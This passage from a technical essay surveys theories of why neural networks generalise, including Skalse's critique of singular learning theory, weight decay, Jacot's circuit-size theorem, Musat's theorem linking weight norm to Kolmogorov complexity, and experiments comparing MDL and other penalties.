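As a result, each attempt gave a bound that multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than 1. If the factor were 2, a 300-bit program could take up to 600 bits of weight space, and the guarantee would weaken with every additional bit of program. Changing the universal machine, by contrast, adds only a fixed number of bits. A cleverer construction might remove the factor, or the architecture might need some further property that nobody has identified. The factor also applies only to simulating the program, and a network may be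 able to compute the same function in fewer bits.

### Which functions get the large volumes?

A theory that converts volume into bits doesn't say which functions have large volumes. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, concludes that it therefore can't explain why neural networks generalise. His example is a model with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2θ3x³ + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

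The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point f(1) = 1. The constant function looks simpler, but it needs five weights whose product is 1, while x⁴ needs only one particular weight and leaves the other 14 a great deal of freedom. Skalse therefore argues that the model will be biased towards x⁴, even though it satisfies the assumptions of singular learning theory.

Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, λ, but a commenter disputed this. If the loss compares whole functions, λ is 5/2 for both x⁴ and the constant function 1, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, as in the two-weight example. But the multiplicity and the volume differ. If the weights are uniform between −2 and 2 and each coefficient must be accurate to within 0.001, x⁴ fills about 120 times as much of the weight space as the constant function. Skalse's conclusion still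 holds after this correction. Rearranging the weights could just as easily give the constant function the larger volume, so the preference comes from the model's design.

In the comments, Murfet separated two questions. One is how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all, which he thought the theory came close to answering. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, which he agreed the theory doesn't yet answer. It does reduce this second question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data, and he considered that real progress. He acknowledged that some people wrongly believed the theory had answered the second question. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

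Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the introductions that Skalse criticised, regarded the polynomial as a pathological case and expected λ to correlate with Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse also expects this correlation for neural networks. They disagree mostly about how much the theory explains without a separate argument for it.

The theory's results also hold in the limit of infinite data, where, as Skalse points out, older learning theory already guarantees good generalisation. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the approximation's errors may be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of weights.

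Skalse also objects that ReLU networks can produce functions with sharp corners. If the loss is the smaller of |w1| and |w2|, the best weights form the same cross as in the two-weight example, but the near-optimal region has about the same width all along each arm. With the smooth loss (w1 × w2)², the region widens towards the centre. The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner concentrates on the most singular points, which is true for the smooth loss but not for the one with corners. Skalse accepts that smooth functions can approximate ReLU, but doubts that the approximation is safe when combined with the limit of infinite data.

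Skalse prefers to study the parameter-function map directly, as researchers do when they measure P(f). *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that this is also learning theory for singular models, and that researchers could still investigate how the results relate to λ. The two approaches are compatible because P(f) is used to compare the volumes of different functions, while λ describes how the volume near one function changes with the tolerance.

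Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something very close to that. If so, the neural network prior would be a kind of circuit prior. The parity function is a difficulty for this view because it has a small circuit but was very rare in Mingard's random networks.

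## From cheap weights to short programs, 1993–2026

A function can be rare among random networks and still be computed by a network with simple weights. Developers can make training look for such weights by penalizing complex ones, and the result then depends on how the penalty measures complexity. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp measured it in bits in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They argued that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs in the training data. For example, a thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 1,000 bits, so weights that hold 100,000 bits could store them all. If the weights hold only 100 bits and still give the right answers, they must have captured some pattern.

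Their method adds random noise to each weight during training, and adjusts the amount of noise to balance the network's accuracy against the information in its weights. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise needs few digits. If the receiver of a message expects weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, sending a weight of 1 takes about 5 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 1/32, and about 2 bits when it is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the output can be pure noise, which takes no bits to send.

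In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Schmidhuber objected that existing measures of simplicity lacked the power and universality of Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can generate a million weights that all equal 7, but penalizing each weight separately would give them a large total penalty. *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, by Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, describes earlier work that encoded networks in a language like assembly code and looked for simple ones with a method related to Levin's search. The paper replaces this language with one based on frequencies, in which a few numbers can describe a large matrix of smoothly varying weights.

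In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) note that no method based on universal induction, including Schmidhuber's, led directly to a practical way of training large networks. Developers mostly use a much simpler penalty.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If w is a weight, g the gradient of the loss with respect to it, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the new weight is

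(1 − ηλ) × w − η × g

Under weight decay, a weight that doesn't help reduce the loss drifts towards zero. Other weights settle where the gradient of the loss balances the decay. In plain SGD, weight decay is the same as adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Krogh and Hertz with formalizing the technique in 1991.

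The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution around zero, the negative logarithm of its density is a constant plus a multiple of w². Minimizing the loss plus the penalty therefore finds the weight setting with the highest posterior density. That setting may not compute the most probable function, because P(f) adds up the probability of all the settings that compute f. Large models now usually use weight decay applied separately from the gradient, and Musat points out that the Bayesian interpretation then no longer holds.

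A small weight can contain a lot of information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares 0.1, or 1/10, with 0.02234, or 1117/50,000. The second number is smaller but takes longer to write down. In principle, a network could store an entire body of text in the digits of one tiny weight. A theorem that connects small weights with simple functions therefore has to limit the precision of the weights. Arthur Jacot does this by tolerating a small error in the output, and Tiberiu Musat does it by rounding the weights.

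### Jacot's theorem: weights and circuit size

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running list of values instead of replacing it. These networks compute real-valued functions, which a Boolean circuit can only approximate. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates f with a typical error of at most ε, and suppose that

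C(f, ε) ≤ c / ε^γ

for some constant c. Halving the permitted error then multiplies this limit by 2^γ.

The theorem covers what Jacot calls the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime, where γ is greater than 2. A Monte Carlo method estimates an average from random samples, and halving its error takes four times as many samples, which corresponds to γ = 2. Jacot thinks language models are far inside the harder regime. In one published measurement, their test error fell in proportion to N^(-0.095) for N training examples. Matching this exponent to the −2/(2 + γ) in Jacot's formula for squared error gives a γ of about 19 (Jacot's figure is 18).

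In this regime, the average of any number of functions with small circuits also has a fairly small circuit. It can be built by picking functions at random and averaging rough versions of many of them with accurate versions of only a few, which takes far fewer gates than building a circuit for each of a million functions. If γ is greater than 2, the few accurate circuits account for most of the gates, so the total is within a constant factor of the limit for a single function. This makes the set of functions with small circuits approximately convex. Convexity is useful because a step-by-step search can't get stuck in a convex problem, whereas no known method for finding the smallest circuit is much better than trying them all. But gates come in whole numbers and have no gradient, so Jacot turns to networks, whose weights vary continuously.

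The network's complexity is a sum over its weights, in which each weight counts more if the output is more sensitive to it. In its simplest form it is

R = Σ |w_i| × s_i

where s_i is the typical size of the derivative of the output with respect to w_i. Unlike the sum of squares, R doesn't change if one doubles the weights into a ReLU neuron and halves the weights out of it.

A network with a low R can lose most of its connections without changing its output much. Jacot's informal argument for this prunes the weights at random:

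1. For each weight, draw a random whole number P_i from a Poisson distribution with mean m_i, and multiply the weight by P_i / m_i. The weight disappears if P_i is zero, but its average value stays the same.
2. The expected squared change in the output is approximately Σ (w_i × s_i)² / m_i, and the expected number of surviving weights is at most Σ m_i.
3. Choose m_i = |w_i| × s_i × R / ε². The expected squared change is then ε², and at most R² / ε² weights survive on average.

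If R is 10 and the permitted error is 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, whether the network started with a million or a billion. A Boolean circuit can imitate the pruned network using about as many gates as the network has connections, apart from logarithmic factors. Step 2 is an approximation, so the rigorous proof uses a more complicated R based on the worst-case sensitivity of each layer.

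Jacot also proves a bound in the other direction, by building a residual network out of circuits, but there is a gap between the two bounds. Suppose that the smallest circuit with an error of 0.01 has a million gates, and that the number of gates grows as 1/ε³. Ignoring constants, the construction gives a network with R ≈ 10,000. Pruning this network to the same accuracy leaves 10,000² / 0.01² = 10^12 connections, which is the square of the original number of gates. Minimizing R therefore guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size.

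The gap can be much smaller if the function is a chain of smooth steps. For a twice-differentiable step with 12 inputs, the best possible γ is 6 and the guarantee is 7.5 instead of 12. Jacot suspects that the full gap occurs only when the intermediate results of the best circuits are very irregular.

The construction also requires that similar inputs have similar outputs. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a small circuit but fails this condition. R therefore measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness.

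Jacot describes training a network as almost equivalent to looking for the smallest circuit. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it concerns the lowest possible R, not the R that training reaches. Weight decay doesn't minimize R, and Jacot leaves to future work a proof that gradient descent finds a near-minimal circuit. The theorem also doesn't imply that functions with small circuits are common among random networks, so it is compatible with the rarity of parity in Mingard's samples.

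Jacot regards the search for small circuits as a weaker but more feasible version of the search for short programs. He notes that the small circuit does worse on tasks whose runtime far exceeds their description length. Function B, whose 200-bit program repeats an update 2^20 times, is such a task unless it has a shortcut.

### Musat's theorem: weights and program length

Musat's theorem concerns a looped transformer, which applies the same block of weights repeatedly until it decides to stop. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and lies within a fixed range. The network's memory grows by one position with each repetition, so it can run any program. For a function f that gives an answer on every input, consider all such transformers that compute f, and let S be the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Musat proves that

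S / δ² ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f)

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If all the non-zero weights equal δ or −δ, the left side is simply the number of non-zero weights. For a function whose shortest program has 2^20 bits, the formula gives 2^20 / 20, or about 52,000.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. At fixed precision, a weight's value contains only a few bits, but its position can contain many more. For example, if a matrix has a million entries, of which 10,000 are non-zero and equal, the non-zero entries can be arranged in about 2^80,800 ways. The position of each non-zero entry therefore stores about 8 bits.

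The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. It starts with a network that has N non-zero weights and removes every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weights. At most about N neurons remain, so identifying the neuron a connection comes from takes about log2 N bits. Listing all the connections takes N log2 N bits, plus a few bits per weight for the values and the layout. A fixed program can read this list and simulate the network. K(f) is therefore at most about N log2 N, and a function with a high K needs many non-zero weights.

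The second half turns a program of n bits into a network, by storing the program as a pattern of non-zero weights:

1. Take a square matrix with about n / (log2 n)² rows, and choose the number of non-zero entries so that there are at least 2^n patterns. This takes about n / log2 n non-zero entries when n is very large. Each program gets its own pattern.
2. Add two counters, one for the row and one for the column. Multiplying the matrix by the column counter selects a column, and a ReLU threshold selects the row. The counters need only a few weights per row, which is negligible beside the pattern.
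3. Read one entry per repetition, decode the pattern, and write the program into the network's memory.
4. Run the program with a fixed set of weights that imitates a universal machine.

At 2^20 bits, the number of weights is still far from the theorem's limit. The formula in the proof gives about 387,000 non-zero weights for storing the program, more than seven times the 52,000 above. The formula's count comes within a factor of two of n / log2 n only when programs reach about two terabytes. With a better choice of matrix, storing a program of 2^20 bits would take fewer weights, but still well over 100,000.

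The network also takes a long time to start. For a program of 2^20 bits, the matrix has about 6.9 million entries, and the network needs as many repetitions to read them. Running longer does not change the sum of squared weights, because the network uses the same weights each time. The penalty therefore does not depend on runtime, and neither does Solomonoff's prior.

### Paying for gates or paying for length

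Jacot and Musat connect small weights with two kinds of simplicity because their networks use weights differently. If one update of function B takes about 900 weights, a feed-forward network has almost a billion because it needs a separate copy for each update. A looped network reuses the same weights, so it has little more than 900. Penalizing weights therefore penalizes gates in the feed-forward network and program length in the looped one, and neither penalty matches the Levin prior.

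Shaw and colleagues show the same effect in bits. They look for a way of encoding a transformer's weights that is as short as the program the transformer runs. Their transformer has a fixed part that acts as an interpreter, and a series of adjustable inputs that hold the program. In the following table, L is the length of the program, S is the space reserved for it, and T is the maximum number of steps. The entries are upper limits, apart from a constant:

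| Encoding | Bits for the weights |
|---|---|
| Rounded weights, space fitted to the program, same weights in every layer | L + log S |
| Without rounding | a multiple of L, plus log S |
| Also without fitting the space | a multiple of S |
| Also without sharing weights between layers | a multiple of S plus a multiple of T |

If the program is 1,000 bits long and S and T are both one million, the first encoding needs about 1,020 bits and the last needs millions. A network with separate weights for each layer needs bits for every step it might take, even if all the layers are identical.

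The first row also avoids the problem Bushnaq found when comparing networks with programs, that each bit of program took up more than one bit of weight space. Shaw and colleagues avoid it by giving groups of weights a shared prior made of several narrow clusters. Spare inputs add no bits because they follow that prior. Drawing each weight independently from one normal distribution wouldn't have the same effect.

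Shaw and colleagues note that a language model that writes out its reasoning can also run longer without a longer description, even if its layers all have different weights. Musat expects his theorem to extend to most looped networks that can run any program. However, a model that must pass intermediate results through written symbols needs additional small circuits to do so.

### The best weights and typical weights

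Musat uses the theorem to compare weight decay with MDL. Suppose training finds the lowest possible loss, including the penalty, and the strength of the penalty is right for the task. Then the total description length of the resulting function and the data, divided by the minimum possible total, approaches 1 as the task becomes more complex. If that minimum is 2^20 bits, the right penalty is about 20 bits for each non-zero weight of size δ. Choosing the right strength therefore requires knowing roughly how long the shortest description is.

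A ratio close to 1 can still mean a large difference in bits. If the total exceeds a minimum of 2^20 bits by 1%, the excess is more than 10,000 bits, so the Solomonoff prior would favour the better explanation by a factor of over 2^10,000. Weight decay could therefore compress almost perfectly and still select a function that is extremely unlikely under this prior.

Musat also investigated whether random weights in a looped transformer give a distribution like Solomonoff's, and obtained a partly negative result. He considered ever wider networks in which all the weights are independent draws from the same distribution. The distribution may change with the width, so there are two cases to consider:

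- If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of a network with a small weight norm approaches zero.
- If the expected number stays finite, the probability that the network ever produces any output approaches zero.

The second case arises because a few weights scattered over a very wide network almost never connect. A network needs at least one weight that leads into another to produce an output, but with 100 non-zero weights and a million neurons in each layer, the chance of this is at most about 1%. The network in Musat's proof also has few non-zero weights for its size, but their positions are carefully chosen.

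The first case remains open, because networks with large norms might still compute simple functions much more often than complex ones. Ordinary feed-forward networks did so in the sampling experiments, where almost no weight was exactly zero. Musat's result rules out the easy argument that random networks favour short programs because they favour small norms.

Giving each function a weight of β^(-S/δ²), for some constant β, also fails to produce Solomonoff's prior. About 2^K functions have programs of K bits, and each would get a weight of about β^(-K / log2 K). To keep their total weight from growing without bound as K increases, β would have to be at least about K. No constant β is large enough for every K, so the weights add up to infinity.

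These results distinguish a function's weight norm from its probability under random weights. In looped networks, the function with the smallest weight norm among those that fit the data may have nearly the shortest program, but random weights may most often compute a different function. A trained network is usually subject to both weight decay, which favors the first function, and P(f), which favors the second.

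### Tests on trained networks

Abudy and colleagues compared an explicit MDL penalty with ordinary penalties in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights to each symbol of a sequence. The MDL penalty counts the bits needed to list the network's units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction. The networks had to predict the next symbol in six artificial languages, and for each language the researchers had a reference network that gives the exact probabilities.

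This penalty has no gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. The initial population included the reference network. The following table shows how far the test loss of the final network was above the best possible value, in percent. L1 penalizes the absolute values of the weights, and L2 penalizes their squares, as weight decay does:

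| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's followed by as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| The same with a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matching brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matching brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The one negative value is possible because the test set is finite. MDL kept or shortened the reference network in every case. It shortened the network for the fragment of English from 870 bits to 414, although the shorter network wrongly gave some correct words a probability of zero. The other penalties allowed larger networks that overfitted the training data. When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights, all the penalties did well on the first three languages, but on the fragment of English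 L2 was 39.3% above the optimum, compared with 0.8% for MDL.

Gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty also moved away from the reference networks, although the test loss was never more than 5% above the optimum. The researchers could run this test on only three languages, and they tried only one strength for each penalty. They couldn't test MDL with gradient descent.

Every run started with a correct network, so the experiment shows which penalties keep a good solution, not which ones help find it. MDL also had an advantage on the language with one kind of bracket, since the reference network for that language came from an earlier search under MDL. The results for nested sums and the fragment of English are better evidence, because the researchers built those networks by hand.

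The poor performance of L2 in a recurrent network doesn't necessarily contradict Musat's theorem. Abudy and colleagues didn't fix the precision of the weights, so a small weight could contain a lot of information. They also didn't adjust the strength of the penalty to the length of the best description, which Musat's result requires. And the reference networks take only 113 to 967 bits to describe, whereas the theorem is about the limit of very long programs.

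Shaw and colleagues tested whether training can find a simple solution when the penalty does favour it. They made a version of their encoding that has a gradient, and trained transformers to compute the parity of a sequence of bits. For comparison, they also set the weights by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights:

| Starting weights | Penalty | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
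|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The penalty strongly favours the hand-made solution, which is over 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights didn't find it. In a simpler network with the same problem, the clusters in the learned prior had merged into one broad cluster, so specifying weights precisely takes many bits. The failure in this case came from the search rather than the measure of simplicity.

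Copying a sequence is another task with a very short program. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), standard transformers learned to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols but failed completely on longer ones. A different way of representing positions helped somewhat. Accuracy improved further when Teney and colleagues also replaced the network's fixed non-linear functions with ones they had optimized on sequences of up to 15 symbols, but it was still imperfect on longer sequences. Across simple algorithmic tasks, functions optimized for one task rarely helped with another, and many made the network worse than a standard transformer. A general preference for short programs would have helped with every one of these tasks that has a short solution.
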